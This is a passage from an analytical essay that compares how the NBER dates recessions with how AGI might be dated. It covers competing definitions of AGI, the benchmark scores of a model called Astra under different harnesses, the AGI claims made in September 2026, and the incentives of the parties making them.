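- personal income, after inflation and without government transfers such as benefits
- the number of jobs on employers' payrolls, outside farming
- the number of people in work, according to a survey of households
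- consumer spending, after inflation
- manufacturing and trade sales, after inflation
- industrial production

The committee looks for the month when activity peaked and the month when it reached its lowest point, or trough. The recession runs from the month after the peak to the month of the trough.

The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions has no fixed rule for weighting its indicators. It rejects the popular rule that a recession means two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). The 2001 recession did not include two such quarters in a row, and a dip too small to be a significant decline could still satisfy the rule.

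This freedom helped the committee date the pandemic recession. The committee normally pays little attention to claims for unemployment insurance because the monthly job figures are more reliable. But those figures describe the part of the month around the 12th, and in March 2020 the American economy collapsed after that. The committee therefore used the weekly claims, which had reached record levels by the end of the month. It also decided that such a deep and widespread collapse counted as a recession even if it proved brief. The recession lasted two months, so a rule requiring "more than a few months" would have excluded one of the sharpest downturns on record.

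The drawback of discretion is that nobody outside the committee can work out its answer in advance. For instance, the committee decided that the downturns of 1980 and 1981–82 were two recessions, partly because the economy had recovered enough between them, but other economists could reasonably have called them a single recession.

### What the delay buys and what it costs

The delay for a peak is the number of months from the peak to the announcement. Activity peaked in December 2007 and the committee said so on 1 December 2008, a delay of 12 months. For the peak of February 2020 it announced its decision on 8 June 2020, a delay of 4 months and the shortest on record. Comparing all six announcements since 1980 with the dates that the committee later gave for the troughs shows how far each recession had gone by the time it became official:

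| Peak | Delay | Length of recession | Stage at the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 months | 6 months | Fifth month |
| July 1981 | 6 months | 16 months | Sixth month |
| July 1990 | 9 months | 8 months | Already over |
| March 2001 | 8 months | 8 months | Last month |
| December 2007 | 12 months | 18 months | Twelfth month |
| February 2020 | 4 months | 2 months | Already over |

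Even a quick announcement can come too late to serve as a warning. The committee's June 2020 announcement came sooner after the peak than any other, but the recession had already ended in April. The committee did not announce the end until July 2021.

The committee takes about twice as long to date troughs as peaks, 15 months on average against 7. It has good reason to be careful, because an economy that seems to be recovering may relapse. In April 2010 it met in person but declined to say that the recession had ended, according to *NBER Committee Holds Off Declaring Recession's 2009 End Until It is Sure* by Frankel, a committee member. Five months later it dated the trough to June 2009.

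By waiting, the committee gets revised data and time to see what happens next. It has not changed any date it has announced since 1978, whereas the NBER revised some of its earlier ones. That record is impressive, but it is better evidence of stability than of accuracy, because only the committee can overrule its dates and nobody has an independent list of true peaks to check them against.

The delay is a problem for people who need to act sooner. A government deciding in the spring of 2008 whether to extend unemployment benefits could not wait until December for the committee's ruling. Financial Advisor's *There's No U.S. Recession Until an Obscure Panel of Eggheads Says It* warned in 2022 that the committee could expect harsh criticism if it did not declare a recession quickly, because its decisions matter so much to markets and politics.

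Many other countries use the two-quarter rule, which makes the answer predictable but is not always faster than the committee, because it requires two full quarters of data. Before the 2020 recession, quarterly American output peaked in the last quarter of 2019, so a second quarter of decline could not have finished before 30 June 2020. The committee had announced the recession three weeks earlier.

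### Could a committee date AGI?

The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The NBER's committee can date a recession without waiting for a declaration, and it can choose a month that no one recognized as a turning point at the time. If AGI can be identified only in retrospect, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, a committee like the NBER's would be better suited to dating it.

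A dating committee for AGI would have a harder job than the NBER's, however. The NBER's committee can find a peak in economic activity without deciding how much activity is enough, but a committee for AGI would have to choose the level of ability that counts. Economists can also test a definition of recession against dozens of past cases, checking whether it picks out the slumps that everyone recognises. AGI will arrive only once, if it has a single arrival at all, so its definition can't be tested this way. The NBER's indicators come mostly from government statistical agencies, while many of the figures on what AI systems can do come from the companies that sell those systems.

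Such a committee could still be useful if it published its indicators and reasons, as the NBER does. It could begin with narrower questions that have better data, such as when AI systems first did most of the programming at large software companies. Its answers would come too late to warn anyone, so it would need to work alongside a faster but less certain warning system. Economists already do this with recessions. Forecasters say that one has probably begun, and the NBER's committee later settles the month it started.

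## What counts as AGI, and the date each definition gives

A committee dating AGI would first have to choose a definition, and the published definitions give very different dates. Some put its arrival in 2023 or earlier, while others exclude even the best models of late 2026. People who disagree about the date often accept the same facts about the models. In 2023, researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), their critics largely agreed about what the model could do but disputed whether that counted as general intelligence.

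### How the term changed

Sources give different dates for the term "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. According to the DeepMind paper, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book that appeared in 2007. Legg co-wrote the paper, so he has a stake in this history, although the paper credits Gubrud with using the term first. Jasmine Sun's history of the idea, *agi (disambiguation)*, published on jasmi.news, credits Goertzel and Legg and gives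 the year as 2002.

Unlike Gubrud, Goertzel set no human standard, and he still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". His definition required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. Musser argues in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning has since shifted, and that people now conflate generality with superhuman intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wants to keep the two separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

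Musser is right about Goertzel's circle, but Gubrud's definition, which predates the AI companies, already combined breadth with at least human-level power. OpenAI's 2018 Charter raised the standard by requiring systems to "outperform" people. In 2008 Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, without mentioning people. By 2023 Legg preferred to measure machines against humans, which he considered the most natural reference point.

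Sun finds that definitions have shifted towards what companies can measure and achieve. She considers a later definition from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, particularly weak. It requires a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". A model could meet that standard years before it outperformed people at most valuable work.

### Effects, internal workings and behaviour

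In AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sort definitions of AGI by whether they measure a system's effects on the world, its internal workings, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They think each kind has a fatal flaw.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its effects. So does the "employment test" of the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The main weakness of such definitions is that nobody can check them in a laboratory, as Kapoor and Narayanan's example of the medical researcher showed. The standard also shifts. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when machines make a task cheap, people move to work that machines don't yet do. "Most economically valuable work" may mean different work in 2030 than in 2018. OpenAI could have fixed a base year, as economists do when they adjust for inflation,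 but it didn't. It also published little evidence on whether Astra meets this standard. According to the news site EconoTimes, the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks.

Small changes in the wording of an economic definition can move the expected date by decades. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave even odds of the full automation of labour by 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from how the survey phrased the question.

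Definitions based on internal workings concern how a system gets its results. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. He said it would be more compact than a person, read far less, and learn and reason much better. The main weakness of these definitions is that researchers cannot easily observe or describe what happens inside a model. Researchers therefore test behaviour instead, as Alan Turing did with his imitation game, and engineers then build systems that pass the test without having the internal property.

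Most definitions now rely on behaviour. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University claimed that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

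The main weakness of behavioural definitions is that companies can improve a system's test scores without making it more useful. The wording can also leave important choices unstated. Aguilera Briones gives the example of "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions.

### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side measures breadth, from narrow to general, and the other measures performance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels:

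| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system can reach a high level at one task, while AGI of the same level requires that performance across a wide range of mental tasks. A version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They thought most earlier ideas of AGI corresponded to "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached.

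The grid gives each level its own date. At the lowest level, a kind of AGI existed by 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argue. The grid rates systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, which avoids the main problem with OpenAI's definition. However, Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks, so nobody can tell from the grid alone whether the models of 2026 are Competent.

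They also left internal workings out of the definition, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that they were willing to add these later if research into the inside of models made them measurable. What counts as AGI would then change because researchers had a new way to measure models.

In the 2026 DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory and social cognition, and propose private tests of each. An independent party would audit the tasks and results. Testers would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Beating the median adult in all ten faculties would be strong evidence of breadth, and reaching the 99th percentile in all ten would be much stronger evidence.

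The date could depend on which group of people AI is compared with. Half of all adults may be unable to program at all, so beating the median adult at programming is far easier than beating the median programmer. Burnell and colleagues give no date, because good tests for several faculties do not yet exist and the profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models. It scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing more than a century of human intelligence tests. Each ability carries 10% of the score,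 and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
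| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage means learning and keeping new information, such as the name of someone the system met yesterday or a balance sheet format it was given last week. Both models scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that long inputs and web search can disguise this weakness, because a model can reread its notes without learning anything. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

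A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% in early 2029, but it is weak evidence of when a system will pass, because memory storage made no progress between the two models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the scheme for using an ordinary average, in which strengths in some areas can hide a catastrophic weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of 0.

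That criticism affects the interim scores more than the date of AGI. A system needs full marks in everything to reach 100%, so the date is the same under any set of positive weights. The weights would matter if someone lowered the pass mark. At 90%, a system with full marks elsewhere could qualify while remembering nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend publishing the score in each area along with the total.

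A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the definition implies. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not just earned a degree. One way to earn a point for physics is to get the top grade in two advanced high-school exams, which only about a fifth of candidates manage. Many well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%, though nobody doubts that they have general intelligence.

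No official body issues scores under this scheme. Anyone can grade a system, and different graders may reach different totals. No later set of scores seems to have replaced the published ones, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 table. GPT-5's 57% is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### The dates people have proposed

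Tyler Cowen called o3 AGI in 2025 on the grounds that he knew AGI when he saw it. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called the model a "jagged AGI". In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test.

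Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself. Marcus prefers tests that he chose in advance. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet on ten varied tasks, and they regarded completing eight as strong evidence of generality. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the model's launch, Marcus (2026) called it impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the ten.

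| Standard | Proponent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Can do things beyond its direct training | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | By 2023 |
| "Emerging AGI" | Morris and colleagues | By 2023 |
| Recognisable on sight | Cowen | 2025, with o3 |
| "Jagged AGI" | Mollick | 2025, with o3 |
| None stated | Brockman | About September 2026, perhaps with Astra |
| None stated | Huang | September 2026 |
| "Competent AGI" | Morris and colleagues | Not by 2023 |
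| Full marks in ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not by 2025 |
| Eight of ten chosen tasks | Marcus and Brundage | Not by September 2026 |
| Creativity and self-understanding | Goertzel | Not by September 2026 |
| Learning and reasoning much better from far less data | Bach | Not by September 2026 |

Some of these people would change their date if they changed their standard. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree about everything Astra can do and still give different answers. On the supervaluationist account of vague words, if each standard in the table is a permissible way to use the term, "AGI has arrived" is currently neither true nor false, while "AGI had arrived by 2015" is false because it is false under every standard.

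Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, reject the exercise because they regard AGI as a vague term whose definitions mainly suit the people trying to build it. They are right to be suspicious of definitions that suit their authors, but some definitions are inconvenient for the people who propose them. Agüera y Arcas, for example, works for Google, yet by his standard AGI arrived before the models that companies now sell as a breakthrough.

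Aguilera Briones used several kinds of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and not under DeepMind's levels, the score out of 100 or a test of learning new skills. The result under an economic definition was inconclusive because there was too little evidence about machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the results are more an illustration than a measurement. The result for learning new skills is also already out of date, because AI systems have since done far better on the puzzles it was based on.

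### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Those puzzles come from the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet devised to test how well a system copes with problems it has never seen. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a different one.

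The difference lies in what the surrounding software, or harness, lets the model keep between moves. The standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so that Astra can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

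| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning raised Astra's score a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Astra's main handicap in the standard setup was probably that it forgot its earlier work. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run with the standard harness.

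OpenAI had already argued for a setup of this kind in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which describes a game where no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained. However, the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fairer.

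Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that this approach awkwardly makes a model seem more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a calculator made a person cleverer.

The adapter result is better evidence of what a machine could do in September 2026. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and a test that takes this memory away from the machine also measures the effect of losing it. The standard result is better for comparing companies. Constantin criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. The choice of harness also affects which company leads. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newer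 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% on the standard harness, behind the 81.2% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Neither score settles whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was efficient at these games, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize cautions that the games are bounded and deterministic, unlike open-ended problems in the world (reported in Buntz, 2026, *Research & Development World*).

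### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society compared Astra with many other proposed tests and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. They include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Others involve learning video games, driving, or making scientific discoveries without help.

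Astra's results vary widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On AutomationBench, Astra scored only 41.4%. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. The choice of test can therefore affect how close Astra appears to AGI.

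The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI could do in September 2026, but not that Astra could have found it. A historian who dates AGI to the first system that met some standard will have to decide whether an unreleased model counts, as historians of computing had to decide how to treat Colossus.

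### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone because, unlike the atomic bomb, it will not quickly change the world. They expect economic effects only after businesses develop useful products, train workers and reorganise, which took decades with electricity. They say danger depends partly on a system's power, meaning what people allow it to do, as well as on its capability. A company's announcement that it has built AGI changes neither, so they think businesses and governments should not treat it as a reason to act.

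Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. That follows if AGI is defined by its effects, which nobody can determine by examining a system on the day of its release. But graders could apply a behavioural definition, such as the score out of 100, as soon as they had access to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that such a score misses what matters, but that objection does not show that people must wait to know whether a system meets the definition.

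The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a region can have vague edges and still be a real destination. Travellers driving to the Alps cannot say which field is the first Alpine one, but they will know they have arrived once they are among the peaks. If AGI is like this, having no identifiable first moment is no reason to deny that AI is heading somewhere different, or to stop preparing for it.

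The analogy answers the argument from vagueness, but Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that entering the region would have large immediate effects. They are probably right about national productivity, but their claim is less convincing for work that a company can do internally. OpenAI's internal model, for example, produced its Navier–Stokes result without businesses first having to reorganise. AI that speeds up AI research could likewise have large effects before most businesses have adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would lead to an explosion of progress, but they accept they could be wrong and call for early warning systems.

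That concession suggests a better set of milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can:

- engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic
- carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- conduct all of AI research and development without people

Each of these also has blurred edges, but it is much clearer why anyone would want to know that AI was approaching it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue persuasively that the label "AGI" adds little to such warnings. But they go too far in saying that no capability threshold is particularly significant, because a system that could run AI research on its own would clearly be worth watching.

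### When it is fair to change the test

People who expect AGI soon often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Musser describes how, after machines mastered chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary to keep machines apart from humans. The accusation is fair if the only problem with the old test is that a machine passed it, but a revision is legitimate if someone can show that a system passed without the ability the test was meant to detect. Deep Blue, for example, played chess at world-champion level but could do nothing else, which showed that excellent chess does not require general intelligence. Chemists similarly found that the nitric-oxide test gave nearly the same reading for oxygen as for common air.

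ARC-AGI is a useful case because its makers have repeatedly replaced the test. Models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The second version lasted little longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a top competition score of 24%, and Faisal gives 91.25% for the following year's winner. On the third version, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* recorded 0.43% for GPT-5.5, only months before Astra's results.

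| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (2024) | 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important" jump and said that intuitions about AI would need to change. ARC Prize presents the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and does not treat a pass as proof of AGI. It can therefore introduce harder versions without contradicting itself, although people may expect more from a benchmark with "AGI" in its name. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. This is true of the adapter result, but is easy to mistake for a claim about AGI itself.

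If designers aim each version of a test at a remaining gap, the test cannot give an arrival date until they run out of gaps. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the ability to invent new ideas. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. If most people cannot solve the new tasks, a machine that fails them may still match ordinary human ability, which is the standard in ARC Prize's own definition of AGI.

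Tests for AGI can also become easier. Musser thinks AI companies now try to collapse the distinction between machine and human that earlier researchers kept defending, and Altman's formula is easier to meet than OpenAI's Charter. Making a test easier needs a reason as much as making it harder does. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. That choice gives an earlier date for any system that could not make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but readers can see the choice and disagree with it.

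Aguilera Briones proposes checking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. By that standard, the bet between Marcus and Brundage is better than most, because they agreed on the tasks and the pass mark almost two years before Astra appeared. If a system completes eight of the ten tasks, Marcus will have to concede the point or explain what he got wrong in 2024. Brockman and Huang did not commit to a test in September 2026, so no particular result could oblige them to withdraw what they said.

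## Who gains from declaring AGI early or late

Brockman and Huang each had something to gain from declaring AGI, and they risked little because no test could refute their claims. Brockman's company, OpenAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huang's company makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Self-interest is the obvious explanation for their declarations, though OpenAI made none in earlier years, when it also had a possible motive because reaching AGI could have limited Microsoft's contractual rights to its technology.

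### Six days in September 2026

Altman spoke first, in an interview that the Sources podcast planned to release on Tuesday 1 September, two days before the launch, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", but he thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". When asked, he said a declaration of AGI would have no significance. He added that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

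Brockman was warmer about the term on 3 September. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", predicted that people would later date AGI to about that time, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, whom Siegler quotes.

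Brockman had already used the phrase in his Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether AI systems that need fewer and fewer rules would end up uncontrollable. Brockman replied that "in some ways" he would say "we're into the AGI era now". He was using the phrase partly to argue for care, because he said safety, security and alignment (making AI do what people intend) were becoming almost the bottleneck to development.

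The AGI Society quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and links to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript does not contain those words. He may well have said them elsewhere, since Fried reported that he gave the same opinion at the briefing.

Huang's post, "AGI has arrived", followed on Sunday 6 September. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips with training Astra, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. Another 400,000 were coming, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) records a similar announcement in March, when Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He did not mention that standard in September,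 and nobody had shown that Astra could meet it.

Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He had already replied to Brockman on launch day that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, despite the benchmark's name, and complained that enthusiasts had been able to try Astra early while sceptics had not. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do.

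Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the reasoning more than to the model. She told Information Age that a high benchmark score shows that a system does well on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that the system has become a fundamentally different kind of intelligence. Her objection is stronger than Walsh's, because a machine might fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy and still match adults across most intellectual work. Whether that failure means the machine isn't AGI depends on the definition.

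### Three claims that sound alike

"We have built AGI" is a claim about a particular system. Anyone can check it once the speaker defines AGI, and a single failure may refute it. Huang came closest to making this claim in public. Brockman personally believed it but would not say so formally on OpenAI's behalf.

Saying "We are in the AGI era" describes a period and commits the speaker to much less than saying that AGI has been built. Brockman told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one after Astra, so on his usage the era could begin before anyone has built AGI. His claim is hard to disprove because the two sides could agree on Astra's failures and disagree only about whether the era can begin while those failures remain.

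"People will later date AGI to now" is a forecast about historians, who could prove it wrong by choosing another date, but not for some years. The launch may also help make the forecast true, because "Welcome to the AGI era" is a convenient quotation for textbook writers who need one to mark AGI's arrival.

Readers could easily miss these differences. Fried wrote that Brockman said Astra could eventually be seen as the arrival of AGI. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, which sounds more like an official finding. In its launch materials, OpenAI also made the narrower claim that Astra was "the world's best computer use model", which is much easier to check because rival models can attempt the same tasks.

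### Who wants which date

Here, an early date means that AGI has already arrived, and a late date means that it is still to come. Some people have a stake in a late date for reasons other than money. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for example, wants governments to stop companies from building AGI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, which makes most sense if AGI has not yet been built.

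| Party | Effect of an early date | Effect of a late date | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI | Gain publicity and perhaps investment, but face more scrutiny | Keep a goal to raise money for, but lose the publicity | The planned share offering is documented; its influence on the claim is inferred |
| Chip sellers, such as Nvidia | Gain an advertisement for their chips | Gain from customers who are still racing to reach AGI | Nvidia's supply of chips is documented; the effect on sales is inferred |
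| Investors | Owners of AI shares gain if the news raises prices | Buyers gain if prices stay lower | Inferred |
| Commercial partners, such as Microsoft | Could have lost rights while the contract clause lasted; can now use the publicity to sell Astra | Kept their rights while the clause lasted | The clause and the sale of Astra are documented; the value of the publicity is inferred |
| Rivals, such as Anthropic and Google | Lose the credit for being first | Gain time to be first themselves | Inferred |
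| Safety campaigners | Gain urgency, but lose the argument that AI companies can still stop short of AGI | Keep that argument, but lose urgency | Aguirre's aim is documented; the effects are inferred |
| Regulators | Gain a reason to act, but may look late | Gain time to prepare, but may wait too long | Inferred |
| Sceptics, such as Marcus | Lose reputation and perhaps a public bet | Gain reputation and perhaps win the bet | The bet is documented; the effect on reputation is inferred |

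Few of these parties would gain only from an early declaration or only from a late one. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. He may be right, but OpenAI had raised enormous sums while AGI was still a goal, and announcing that it has reached that goal would give investors reason to ask what they are now paying for. Nvidia likewise sells chips both to companies that think they have built AGI and to companies still trying.

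Marcus's case is more complicated than the table suggests, because Astra's success helped his scientific reputation even as it threatened his reputation as a sceptic. He has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds explicit, symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize reported that Astra built such models while playing its games, and Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating".

### What happened to share prices

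American markets were closed on the Monday after Huang's post. On Tuesday, Roytburg reports, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%. They had also fallen, by 0.3%, after his announcement in March. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose by 2%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, pointed out that the gains had gone to the companies most dependent on OpenAI. He thought Astra had given OpenAI the best model for the first time in about a year.

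If Huang hoped to raise Nvidia's share price, there is no sign that he succeeded. One day's price is poor evidence either way, because other news moves it too. Luria's explanation for the gains elsewhere does not require anyone to believe that Astra is AGI. Traders could have bought CoreWeave because they expected OpenAI to need more computers.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect rapid growth want to borrow, so both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed forecasts that AI would make the economy grow by 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. They had risen by three to four points since 2021 but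 were still far below that level.

Halperin's argument also shows why a convincing declaration could hurt the person who makes it. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 today at a real interest rate of 2%, but only about $39 at 10%. Nvidia's profits in ten years would have to more than double to make up for the difference.

However, interest rates do not settle whether Astra is AGI, because they reflect what investors expect to happen to the economy. A system could meet a behavioural definition of AGI years before it raised growth. Halperin also complained to Roytburg, fairly, that he had spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists between music services, but this is not evidence about Astra.

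### Did OpenAI declare AGI because it paid?

The incentive explanation amounts to a rule: a party declares AGI when it expects to gain more than it loses.

declare if: publicity + investment + legal advantages > lost credibility + legal trouble + damaged partnerships

This rule can explain any behaviour if people estimate the gains and losses only after seeing what a party did. They can infer that the gains were larger if OpenAI speaks, or that the losses were larger if it stays silent. A better test is to find a change in the gains or losses and see whether OpenAI's behaviour changed with it.

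The clearest change is the end of the Microsoft clause, which OpenAI and Microsoft dropped about four months before the launch. By September OpenAI was also preparing its stock offering, at a valuation of more than $852 billion according to Information Age. When reporters asked for a formal declaration, Brockman brought up the contract himself, which suggests that people at OpenAI used to have it in mind when they talked about AGI. These facts fit the rule so far.

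But while the clause was in force, declaring AGI might have freed OpenAI from some of Microsoft's rights, and it might also have started a damaging fight with Microsoft. Dropping the clause removed both possibilities, so the rule predicts more talk of AGI afterward only if OpenAI had thought the risk of a fight outweighed the possible benefit.

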